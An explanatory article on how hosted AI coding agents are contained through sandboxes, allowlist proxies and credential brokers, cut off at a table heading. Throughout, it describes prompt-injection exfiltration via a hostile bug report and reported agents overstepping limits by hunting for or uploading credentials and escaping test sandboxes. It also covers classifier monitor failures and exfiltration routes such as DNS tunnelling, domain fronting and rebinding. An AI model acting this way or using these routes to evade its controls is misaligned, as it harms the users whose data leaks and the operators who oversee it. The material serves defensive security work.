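# Hosted AI agents with filtered network access and credentials kept outside the sandbox

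## What a hosted agent is and why its surroundings are restricted

A hosted AI agent is a language model that works on a task the user describes, running on its provider's computers instead of the user's own. An *agent* works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file, reads the result and chooses the next action until it finishes or gives up. Since the model only produces text, a second program, the *harness*, calls it, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. The agent's commands run in a *sandbox*, an isolated container or virtual machine with its own files and processes. A *hosted runtime* is a sandbox that the provider operates on its own infrastructure, together with the services around it. OpenAI runs one for its coding agent Codex, and Anthropic runs another for Claude Code on the web.

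A sandbox with no network access would be safe but of little use, because programming work needs software packages from public registries, calls to other companies' services, and a place to deliver the result. Many of those services require a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that lets anyone who holds it use the service. Providers have therefore put two more components outside the sandbox. An *outbound proxy* is a server that receives the sandbox's internet requests, forwards those to destinations on an *allowlist*, and refuses the rest. A *credential broker* stores the credentials and adds them to approved requests, so the agent can use a key without reading it.

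### A bug report with hostile instructions

Suppose a company keeps its online shop's code in a repository, a shared store of a project's files and their history. Someone files a bug report saying that checkout fails for certain orders, and an employee asks a hosted agent to fix it. The agent reads the report and installs the packages the shop's code needs. To reproduce the fault, it calls the test version of a payment service's API (the interface through which programs use a service), which requires a key. It then pushes its fix to a branch, a separate line of changes that a person can review before merging it into the main code.

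Fixing a reported bug is a routine job for an agent, but strangers can file bug reports, and an attacker can use one to steal code. *Agent internet access*, OpenAI's documentation page on network settings for Codex, gives an example. The report claims that a script produces an error and asks the reader to run it and provide the output. The script sends the latest commit (the most recent recorded change to the code) to an outside web server. An agent that complies gives company code to the attacker while appearing to reproduce the bug, which is what a good programmer would do first.

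This is a *prompt injection*, text an agent reads while working that gets it to follow someone else's instructions. The result is *exfiltration*, sending data to a party who should not have it. A small change would make the script look for the payment key instead of the commit, and another would make it overwrite the main code. All three versions will come up again because different parts of the design stop them.

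### Where harm can come from

The checkout job can go wrong even without an outside attacker. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account of the company's main agent products, sorts the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers.

User misuse includes carelessness as well as malice. The employee might tell the agent to bypass an annoying check, or paste in a destructive command without understanding it. External attackers include whoever wrote the bug report and anyone who uses conventional hacking techniques against the proxy or the harness.

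A model can misbehave without a hostile outsider or a careless user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of such cases. In one, an agent hit an authentication error and searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes past what the user would have approved. In the checkout job, if the test key expired, the agent might find a key for live payments in an old configuration file and try it.

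Anthropic's engineers observe that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The newest models do seem more restrained. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of them and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than earlier models did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict.

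### Asking the user

The simplest safeguard is for the harness to ask the user to approve each risky command before running it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched with this rule for file changes, shell commands and network access, and users approved roughly 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer figure of 97%.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of habit by itself, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they approve individual commands out of habit. Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and partway through each session it swapped one permission prompt for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5%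 after fifty or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces the prompts, so engineers working on a production system may well catch more than 13.6% of such commands. Those two facts less easily explain why the refusal rate fell over a session.

By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for some class of shell commands, so they were no longer asked to approve those commands. Asking for approval every minute is also impractical for a hosted agent, because people start it and then leave it alone for an hour.

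Approval also relies on the user to stop attacks, but an attacker can trick the user into passing malicious instructions to the agent. In February 2026, in an authorised exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt read like ordinary task instructions, but one setup step was to read the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep their credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran the prompt. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeat runs.

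That result comes from one prompt by one skilled author, so it doesn't show how often phishing succeeds in general. Anthropic's defences inside the model failed because they compare an action with what the user wants, and here the user had typed the prompt. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, by keeping the credentials file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

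### Training the model and checking its actions

Developers also train models to ignore injected instructions, and they have made real progress. OpenAI built an attacking model, GPT-Red, and used the injections it generated to train GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, then failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Indirect attacks, such as the hostile bug report, arrive in web pages, emails, repositories and similar sources, and these succeeded 3.77% of the time.

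Rates like these depend heavily on the test. On an indirect injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers beat the same GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases. They beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts and in 0.2% on a single attempt, according to figures reproduced in Bruce Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test included. Gray Swan has since published an independent tracker that shows large differences between models. Over 15 different attacks, the chance of compromise ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models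 Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5, with its product safeguards on, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running under an automatic check of their actions. This is impressive, but by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tries), it is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The uncertainty is wider than that because the 720 tries were 72 scenarios run ten times each. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model, Opus 4.7, and a determined attacker would tune them against the current one.

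Small rates matter because the attacker chooses when and how often to try. If the 0.2% rate for Opus 5 held outside the laboratory, an attacker who gave the same bug report to a thousand agents could expect about two to obey it. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The automatic check in the Trajectory Labs test is a *classifier*, a second model that judges each proposed action before the harness carries it out. Anthropic built one for Claude Code, called auto mode. It uses the user's messages and the agent's commands but ignores the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. In the first published evaluation, it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, but it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts and 17% of real overeager actions. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, of which it missed about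 nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said as broader consent than it was. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise rewriting the code's shared history.

Later results are better. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with the 1,053 testers. On attacks that the safety firm Apollo Research wrote to defeat it, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. But BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary, reports a separate stress test in which 81% of the out-of-scope actions got through. Another Claude model supplied most of the labels in that test, and the scenarios varied how precisely the user had stated the task, so the figure describes hard cases. Some of the actions never reached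 the classifier, but it missed 70% of those that did.

A classifier does better than a tired human, but it can still fail. The programmer Simon Willison made this objection when auto mode appeared. He distrusts protections that rely on AI because they are non-deterministic, and he wants a sandbox that restricts files and network connections deterministically. Anthropic takes a similar position, telling customers in its documentation for managed agents that model behaviour is not a security control, as Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes.

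### The containment argument

Training and classifiers change how often an agent attempts something harmful. Restricting its surroundings changes what happens when it does. The case for the hosted design comes down to five premises, which together make up the *containment argument*:

1. Code in the sandbox affects the outside world only through channels that the operator gives it.
2. Every channel passes through a control that the agent cannot change.
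3. The approved destinations cannot pass data to a hostile party.
4. Credential values never enter the sandbox.
5. With those credentials the agent can do only what the task requires.

They support three separate conclusions, and it pays to keep these apart, because a product can secure one and miss another.

Premises 1 to 3 protect data, but only if all three hold. The script in the original bug report posts the latest commit to a stranger's server. That request has to leave through a channel (premise 1), and the channel leads to the outbound proxy, whose rules the agent cannot edit (premise 2). The proxy refuses any server that is not on the allowlist. The attacker would therefore need an approved destination that will pass the commit along, which premise 3 excludes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) makes a related point about the first two premises: without limits on the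 network, a compromised agent could send sensitive files out, and without limits on the file system, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Premise 3 is the easiest for a customer to undo. Codex gives the agent no internet access by default, but customers can allow access to every domain or to a preset list of common software sources. Simon Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, counted 71 domains on that list and remarked that any of them might offer a way to exfiltrate data. This kind of problem arose in practice with Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork, which could be led to upload a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own approved address.

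Keeping credentials outside the sandbox (premise 4) protects them even when the first three premises fail. If the script searches for the payment key, it finds nothing worth stealing, whether or not the proxy has a hole. In Anthropic's words, "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated", whether the cause is a user, an inventive model or an attacker. The phished prompt of February 2026 worked because the credentials were in a file that Claude Code could read.

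The agent can use a key that it cannot read, because the broker adds the credential to any approved request, whether the idea for the request came from the employee or from the bug report. Premise 5 limits the damage that an agent can do through this legitimate access. If the payment key works only on the test service, a deceived agent can use it only to disrupt test orders. Claude Code on the web applies a similar limit through a proxy for git, the program that records and shares code changes. The proxy checks that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch before it attaches the real GitHub credential, so it would block an agent that followed the bug report's instructions to overwrite the main code. Premise 5 depends on premise 2 here, because the check would not work if the agent could edit it. Where the outside service enforces the limit itself, as with a read-only key, premise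 5 does not depend on premise 2.

The argument is appealing because it doesn't depend on why the agent misbehaves. The same proxy restricts the agent whether the cause is a careless employee, an overeager model or a hostile bug report. A firm boundary also reduces interruptions for the user. Inside Anthropic, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. But the argument holds for a given system only if its premises are true of that system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* discloses that in 2026 Claude models got out of test environments and into the systems of three real organisations.

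The argument also does not cover the work itself. The agent is allowed to push its branch through an approved channel, so if the bug report led it to write a security hole into the checkout code, the hole could go out with the fix even if every premise were true. Partly for this reason, OpenAI tells Codex users to review the agent's output and work log, and the employee who asked for the repair still has to read the code before merging it.

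## Where the agent's reasoning and its code run

Containment depends on code in the sandbox affecting the outside world only through channels the operator gives it. That is hard to guarantee on an employee's laptop, which also holds personal files, saved passwords and open connections to company systems. A hosted runtime runs the code on a machine without any of these. But that machine may also run other customers' work, so security depends heavily on how well the sandbox is isolated and on what the provider saves when a run ends.

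### On the user's machine and off it

When Claude Code runs on a laptop, it uses a process sandbox, in which the operating system limits what each command can do. Anthropic uses Seatbelt for this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands can read files, but they can write only inside the project folder and have no network access by default. A more privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce these limits for each command. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can get that process to run a command without these limits.

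Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork uses a local virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own *kernel* (the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices). Code in the virtual machine can access the folder the user selected and Claude's settings folder, but nothing else on the laptop. At first the harness also ran inside the virtual machine, so no process outside had the authority to grant an exception. But Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the harness out and left code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts the files and network connections available to the agent's code.

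Code that breaks out of a hosted runtime reaches the provider's servers and perhaps other customers' data, but not the employee's laptop. For this reason, most of Anthropic's security work before it launched code execution in its claude.ai chat product was conventional, such as network configuration and authentication between internal services. OpenAI likewise distinguishes between the cloud version of Codex, which runs in containers that OpenAI manages, and the local version, which relies on the user's operating system.

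### What a kernel flaw exposes

A program uses *system calls* to have the kernel do things the program can't do alone, such as opening a file or a network connection. Isolation technologies differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

A *container* is a group of ordinary processes that share the kernel of the host, the machine they run on. Linux uses namespaces to give each container its own view of files, processes and network connections, and control groups to cap its memory and processor time. Containers are fast, but their system calls go straight to the host's kernel. An exploitable flaw in the kernel code that handles one of these calls may let a program in the container take over the host and every other container on it. The program could then bypass the outbound proxy if the host had another route to the internet.

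gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It is a *user-space kernel*, meaning that it runs as an ordinary program without a kernel's privileges. It answers the container's system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of calls to the host, so many flaws in the host's kernel are out of reach. An attacker would usually need one bug in gVisor and another in the few host calls that gVisor can make. The drawbacks are slower system calls and some programs that don't work.

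Amazon's Firecracker starts a small virtual machine for each workload, so the sandbox has its own Linux kernel. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel controls only that virtual machine. To escape, the attacker needs a second flaw, in Firecracker, the host kernel's support for virtual machines, or the processor. Firecracker simulates only a few devices, which leaves less code to attack.

Control of the virtual machine's kernel still matters if some of the safeguards are inside the machine. Cowork has six main isolation mechanisms, and only two of them would still work if an agent gained full administrator rights in the virtual machine. In hosted Claude Code sessions, Anthropic runs the customer's setup script as administrator, so only controls outside the machine can restrain a malicious script.

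Providers don't always disclose which isolation technology they use. Anthropic runs claude.ai's code in gVisor and gives each hosted Claude Code session a virtual machine. It also sells Managed Agents, which runs agents for companies building their own products. Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* describes that service's sandboxes as isolated Linux containers and mentions no further layer of isolation. OpenAI also describes Codex's sandboxes only as isolated containers. A customer can't tell from the word "container" alone whether a single kernel flaw would expose the host.

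Anthropic reports that gVisor and its virtual machine software have been dependable across its products, and that its own allowlist proxy was the part that failed. This account is self-reported but plausible, since skilled attackers have been testing the standard tools for far longer than any component built for agents.

### From one container to three parts

Isolation doesn't protect a credential that is in the sandbox with the agent's code, as it was in Anthropic's first design for Managed Agents. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that one container held the harness, the sandbox and the session log, which recorded everything that happened. This design was simple to build because the harness could edit files directly and the engineers didn't have to design interfaces between services.

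The same container also held credentials. Programs commonly keep these in environment variables or files, which other programs in the container can often read. An attacker therefore only had to use a bug report to convince Claude to read its own environment. With the stolen tokens, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

Anthropic separated the three parts and moved the tokens to where generated code could not reach them. It could have issued tokens with narrower permissions instead, but that would have meant guessing what Claude could not do with a limited token, and such guesses go out of date as models improve.

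The harness now runs outside the sandbox and sends it work by calling `execute(name, input)`, which takes a tool's name and input and returns text. In the checkout job, if Claude asks to run the shop's tests, the harness passes the command to the sandbox through `execute` and gets the test output back.

If the container crashes during the tests, the harness treats this as a failed tool call and reports the error to Claude. If Claude retries, `provision({resources})` builds a new container from a standard recipe. Previously, the crash would have destroyed the whole session.

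The harness can crash too. It writes each event to the session log, which is now outside both the harness and the sandbox. After a crash, `wake(sessionId)` starts a new harness, which fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and resumes from the last event. Anthropic does not explain what happens to a command that finished just before the crash but had not been logged. The new harness might run it again, which would be harmless for a test but could duplicate an order.

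The new design also gave engineers a better way to investigate faults. In the old design, a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a command line inside a container that often held customer data, which Anthropic considered unacceptable.

Agents outside hosted services have similar weaknesses. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar open-source agents, which run on machines their users control and can work with files, email and other accounts. In all four, the code that controlled access to files had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. The study excluded coding agents because they have more tightly controlled boundaries, so its results don't show that hosted products share this flaw.

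But another of their findings does apply to Anthropic's new design. All four agents put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context, the text the model considers when choosing its next action. Separating the harness from the sandbox doesn't change this, because the text `execute` returns goes into the same context as the employee's request. A hostile file can therefore still influence Claude, even though its code can't reach the harness.

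### Why the first response came sooner

Separating the parts also reduced the time to first token, the wait between the service accepting a task and the model producing the first fragment of its reply. The median fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%.

In the old design, the model couldn't start until the container had cloned the repository, started the harness and fetched any waiting events, even in a session that would never run a command. Now the model can start as soon as the harness has the waiting events from the log. Anthropic's engineers write that Claude requests a container only when it needs one, while Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the container starting while Claude reasons. In both accounts, the first token no longer has to wait for the container. Large repositories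 and slow container starts may have caused the longest waits, which would explain the larger improvement at the 95th percentile.

Anthropic gives no absolute times, and the measure covers only the wait for the first token. The checkout job needs the shop's code almost immediately, so some of that wait may move from before Claude's first sentence to before its first command.

GitHub reduced its Copilot cloud agent's start-up time by preparing the environment in advance. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent starts 20% faster with Actions custom images* (2026) reports a gain of over 20%, on top of a 50% improvement in March. If both figures are reductions in start-up time, the agent now starts in about 40% of the time it took before March.

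### A session from creation to rebuild

Anthropic has not applied the three-part design to every product. One exception is Claude Code on the web, which it now calls *cloud sessions*. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* announced their general availability in September 2026. In these sessions, Claude Code starts inside the virtual machine, alongside the commands it runs. The GitHub credentials stay outside, but Claude Code has to contact the model. Anthropic warns that this connection stays open even when the customer disables network access, and that data may leave through it. This is technically consistent with premise 1, because Anthropic provides the channel on purpose, but a customer who has set network access to "None" could easily assume that no channel exists.

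For the checkout job, Anthropic creates a fresh virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux and clones the shop's repository into it. The machine has about four virtual processors, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk. In the *setup phase*, the customer's script then installs whatever the shop's code needs. If the script finishes within roughly five minutes, Anthropic saves a snapshot of the disk, and for about seven days new sessions in the same environment (a saved configuration) start from that snapshot. The snapshot contains files but no running processes, so if the shop needs a database, the script can install it once, but Claude has to start it in every session.

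In the *agent phase*, Claude Code launches, reads the bug report and starts choosing commands. If it asks the employee a question and gets no answer, the virtual machine pauses after a few minutes with its files saved. The employee's next message restores the same machine and restarts Claude Code.

After a longer absence, Anthropic may reclaim the machine. Reopening the session then creates a new machine and restores the conversation, but any tests that were still running are lost and Claude has to rerun them. File changes that Claude never pushed are not listed among the restored items, so the employee may lose them. A session also counts as inactive while it waits for someone to approve the use of a connected tool, so it can expire before that person returns.

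Codex follows a similar sequence in a container. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the setup script has internet access even when the agent will have none, and Codex removes the setup secrets before the agent phase begins. OpenAI saves the resulting container for up to 12 hours. When a new task resumes it, Codex checks out the task's branch and can run a maintenance script to update packages.

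Copilot's cloud agent works in a temporary environment on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. According to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*, customers list setup steps in a file in the repository. GitHub ignores the file unless it is on the default branch, which usually holds the main version of the code, so an agent can't add one just by pushing its own branch.

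| | Claude Code cloud sessions | Codex cloud | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Fresh virtual machine | Container | Temporary GitHub Actions environment |
| Time limit for setup | About 5 minutes to qualify for a snapshot | None listed | 59 minutes |
| Starting point for later runs | Disk snapshot, for about 7 days | Saved container, for up to 12 hours | Image that GitHub prepares in advance |

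The products also respond differently when setup fails. Copilot skips the remaining steps and starts work with whatever is installed. A Claude Code session either fails to start or starts without the missing software. In the hosted environments OpenAI offers to developers building their own agents, a failed setup command prevents the agent from starting. An agent with missing packages may try to install them by trial and error, which GitHub describes as slow and unreliable.

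### What a later run inherits

Saved state makes agents faster, but it also lets one run affect another without sending anything through the outbound proxy. The simplest protection is to save nothing. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* says each session of its web-based coding agent gets its own sandbox, which Mistral deletes when the session ends. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* says Managed Agents sessions do not share files, even when they use the same configuration. For machines that customers run themselves, GitHub recommends using each for a single job, and OpenAI warns that agents sharing an environment can access the same files and credentials.

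A setup snapshot is risky because one bad package can affect many runs. Suppose the shop's setup script installs a package that an attacker has recently taken over. In Claude Code, the malicious package would be on the disk of every new session in that environment for up to about a week. In Codex it would last at most 12 hours, but on Business and Enterprise plans all users of an environment share its saved container, so the package would also reach colleagues' tasks. A Codex team can clear the saved container with a reset button. A Claude Code team can force a new snapshot by changing the setup script, but sessions that are already open keep the old files until Anthropic rebuilds their machines.

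The hostile bug report can't contaminate Claude Code's snapshot as directly, because the model reads the report in the agent phase, and packages the agent installs in that phase don't carry over to other sessions. The damage can still persist within the same session. A paused machine resumes with its altered files. If the machine is rebuilt, it starts clean, but Anthropic restores the conversation, which still contains the hostile report and anything Claude concluded from it.

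An injection can also persist through the repository. Codex reads project-specific instructions from `AGENTS.md`, and Claude Code reads them from `CLAUDE.md`. Claude Code sessions can also run commands from a settings file in the repository whenever they start or resume. If an agent follows the bug report and changes one of these files, and the employee merges the change without noticing, later sessions will load the attacker's instructions from the repository. Anthropic expects this kind of attack to become more important as agents keep more state between sessions, and thinks classifiers will need to check that state when a session starts.

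The repository could even undermine premise 1 in Codex, where setup has more network access than the agent. An agent with no internet access might still leak data by leaving a command for a later run to execute. Suppose the bug report gets such an agent to add an install hook, a command that runs automatically when someone installs the project's packages. Nothing leaves the sandbox during this first task. The employee then opens a pull request (a proposal to merge the changes) and starts a second task on the same branch to fix a failing test. Codex resumes the saved container, checks out the branch and runs the maintenance script, which installs packages and triggers the hook. In OpenAI's published order of steps, the script runs before Codex applies the agent's internet restrictions, so the hook could send the shop's code to the attacker. This is a deduction from the documentation, not a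 demonstrated attack.

Managed Agents has a scheduled process called Dreaming that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and updates the memories that later sessions use. Nobody has to merge these updates. Anthropic designed Dreaming to help agents learn from recurring mistakes, but it could also save an injected instruction as if it were a lesson from past work. Pirch and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents that summarise their own history, because malicious text can survive in the summary. They recommend recording where each memory came from and cleaning it before reuse.

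## Sending all outbound traffic through one proxy

An outbound proxy can refuse only the requests that reach it, so the allowlist cannot stop the hostile script in the checkout job if the script can open a connection that avoids the proxy. Premise 2 is that every channel passes through a control the agent cannot change. Whether this holds depends on how the provider routes the sandbox's traffic to the proxy and on what controls any traffic that takes another path.

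### Requested and enforced proxying

Most programs that make web requests check environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` for a proxy's address and, if they find one, send their requests there. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026), the local version of Codex sets `HTTP_PROXY` and `ALL_PROXY` for every process it starts. But a program can ignore these variables, and a script can delete them with a single command and then try to connect directly to an attacker's server. Security depends on whether that direct connection works.

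A firewall rule can stop traffic from bypassing the proxy by dropping every packet that isn't addressed to the proxy. The rule is easy to add to an existing container, and the example container in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* uses a firewall to control outbound traffic. But if the rule operates inside the sandbox, code with administrator rights there may be able to delete it.

A network namespace can give the sandbox a private network with no route to the internet, and the operator then adds a single exit. In Claude Code's local sandbox, the exit is a Unix domain socket (a connection point between programs on the same machine) that connects to a proxy outside the sandbox. Other programs on the machine may also have Unix domain sockets, which can be unintended exits. For example, a container manager's socket might let the agent's code start a new container with no restrictions. Codex's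 local proxy blocks all such sockets except those the user lists, though a setting whose name begins with "dangerously" allows them all.

The strictest option is a virtual machine with no network card. Code that takes over the machine's kernel can rewrite firewall rules and namespaces, but it can't add hardware that the host doesn't provide.

Hosted products can set the proxy environment variables and also remove the direct route to the internet. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex internet access not working*, a developer's tests failed in Codex cloud with a "network unreachable" error, and another user replied that the program had to use the proxy variable. A program gets this error when it has no direct route. A secure design needs that restriction, because the variable only tells programs where the proxy is. Local Codex is less strict. If a user turns on network access without the separate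 proxy feature, which is off by default, commands can connect directly to any server.

Anthropic's cloud sessions also appear to keep the rules outside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic, when a customer changes the network access level, running sessions follow the new setting within about a minute.

### One request, step by step

Providers publish few details of how their proxies decide which connections to allow. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an early open-source system in much more detail. Box runs each agent job in a Firecracker virtual machine with no network card. The machine can exchange data with its host only through vsock, a direct channel between the two. Each machine has its own proxy on the host. A separate program, the signer, checks each connection against a policy and signs a record of its decision.

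Suppose the checkout agent calls the payment service's test API at `api.payments.example`, which is on the allowlist:

1. The calling program reads the proxy variable and connects to a small forwarder inside the virtual machine, which passes the traffic over vsock to the proxy. The program doesn't look up the payment service's address.
2. The program sends `CONNECT api.payments.example:443`, which asks the proxy to open a tunnel to that host on the usual HTTPS port. This request is not encrypted, so the proxy can read the name.
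3. The proxy finds the name on the allowlist, looks up its numerical address and checks that the address is not in a forbidden range.
4. The proxy asks the signer to decide, and the signer allows the connection.
5. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked.
6. The program starts TLS, the encryption used by HTTPS. Its opening message includes the server name in readable form, so that a machine hosting many sites can present the right certificate. Before forwarding any of the tunnel's data, the proxy checks that this name matches the one in the `CONNECT` request.
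7. The proxy then passes the data in both directions.

Without the check in step 6, a program could ask for a tunnel to an approved host and then give the name of a different site on the same machine. Some programs encrypt the opening message, including the server name, so Box can't compare the two names and refuses the connection.

The script in the original bug report fails earlier, because the attacker's server is not on the allowlist. By default, if the signer's policy permits a connection to an unlisted server, Box holds it for up to two minutes while a person on the host decides whether to allow it. Nothing inside the virtual machine can grant the approval. However, Box can open up to 30 approval requests a minute, far more than most people would read carefully. A stricter setting refuses unlisted servers immediately.

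Ghosh, who built Box, ran 13 scripted end-to-end checks on real hardware, and all passed. They confirmed that the virtual machine's only network interface was the internal one its own programs use to communicate with each other, and that a request to an unlisted site failed when nobody approved it. Ghosh has not yet tested Box with a capable agent instructed to get out.

### Looking up names and checking addresses

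Looking up a domain name can itself send data out of the sandbox. The domain name system (DNS) turns names into numerical addresses. To resolve `x.attacker.example`, a DNS server may have to query the attacker's name server about `x`. The script in the bug report could therefore split the latest commit into short encoded pieces and look up a name with each piece in place of `x`. The attacker would receive the code without the sandbox ever connecting to the attacker's server. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had used DNS to reach an outside chatbot.

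Box's virtual machine can't make DNS queries. But moving every lookup to the proxy doesn't by itself stop data from leaking, because the proxy would send the same encoded name to the same server. So if a name isn't on the allowlist, Box looks it up only after both the signer and a person have allowed the connection.

The proxy also needs to check the IP address that a domain name resolves to, because it can often reach internal machines that the sandbox can't. One sensitive target is a cloud provider's *metadata service*, which gives a cloud machine information about itself and often temporary credentials. The service usually has a fixed internal address, such as 169.254.169.254, and an attacker who controls a domain can point it to that address. If the allowlist includes that domain, a proxy that checks only names could fetch the credentials and return them to the agent.

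Box refuses private, metadata and similar internal addresses even if they are on the allowlist. Local Codex also blocks allowlisted names that resolve to private addresses, unless the user has enabled access to private networks. Docker's agent sandboxes block private addresses by default, but they skip this check for hosts the user has explicitly allowed, to improve performance. An attacker who controls the DNS records of an allowed host could therefore expose an internal service.

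A complete list of forbidden addresses is hard to write, partly because the same address can take several forms. Ghosh used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, and found two gaps in Box's list. A block on a range of IPv6 addresses could miss the IPv4 addresses that the range covered, and one special range was missing. Ghosh fixed both. On many cloud machines, the host's public address doesn't appear on any of its network interfaces, so operators still have to supply it themselves. Otherwise, a sandbox with permission to reach that address could connect to services on the host.

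Even a complete list of blocked addresses can be bypassed if the proxy looks up the hostname again when it connects. In this attack, called *DNS rebinding*, the attacker's name server can return a harmless public address for the check and the metadata service's address for the connection. Box prevents this by looking up the name once and connecting to the address it checked.

OpenAI says Codex's local proxy reduces the risk of DNS rebinding but doesn't eliminate it, because the proxy doesn't ensure that it connects to the address it checked. OpenAI advises users who expect hostile DNS to add controls at a lower network layer. An attacker must control a domain name that the user's rules allow, so the risk is greatest with broad rules, such as one that allows every public host.

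### What the proxy can read

By default, Box passes most HTTPS traffic through without decrypting it, so it can read the host, port and server name but not the path, headers or contents. For the checkout agent's calls to the payment service, the record would show a connection to `api.payments.example`, but not whether the agent created a test order or cancelled a hundred of them.

Claude Code's built-in local proxy has the same limit. It filters traffic by hostname alone, and Anthropic tells users who need to inspect encrypted traffic to supply their own proxy. Docker's proxy doesn't inspect the contents of traffic either.

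This still allows *domain fronting*, in which the visible server name differs from the site named inside the encrypted request. A program could ask for a tunnel to an approved site, repeat that site's name in the TLS opening message, and then name a different site in the encrypted request. If both sites use the same content delivery network, and that network accepts the mismatch, the request reaches the unapproved site. The server-name check can't catch this version, because both of the names it compares belong to the approved site. Box would have to decrypt the connection to detect it, although Ghosh lists domain fronting among the weaknesses that Box closes.

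To decrypt HTTPS, a proxy maintains two encrypted connections, one with the program in the sandbox and one with the outside service. It presents the program with a certificate for `api.payments.example`, signed by its own certificate authority. The program accepts this certificate only if the sandbox is set up to trust that authority. The proxy can then read and change the whole request. Vaughan lists three uses for this in Codex: adding authentication tokens, recording which parts of an API the agent contacts, and blocking methods that could change data.

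A proxy that passes encrypted traffic through without decrypting it can't enforce some of the rules that hosted products offer, because HTTPS encrypts each request's method and path. OpenAI lets Codex cloud customers restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the HTTP methods normally used to read data. GitHub lets Copilot administrators allow a single path on a host, such as one project's folder on a package server. To enforce either rule on HTTPS traffic, a product has to decrypt the request or examine it before the program encrypts it.

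Decryption adds risks. Anyone who obtained the authority's private key could impersonate other sites to the sandbox. Box limits the damage by creating a separate authority for each virtual machine, valid only for the hosts whose requests need a credential. The proxy also has to interpret complicated input from a hostile sender. The most serious bug that fuzzing found in Box let an oddly written request inside a decrypted connection carry a real credential while addressed to a different site, and the signed record named only the approved host. Ghosh fixed this bug as well.

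A stricter setting makes Box decrypt traffic to every approved HTTPS host, but this breaks programs that accept only a specific certificate. Box still doesn't check whether an approved host should receive what the agent sends.

### Traffic outside the allowlist

Premise 2 requires a control on every channel, though not necessarily the same one. Several kinds of traffic in hosted products bypass the customer's allowlist. Some of this traffic goes through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools and data.

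| Product | Traffic outside the allowlist | Control that applies instead |
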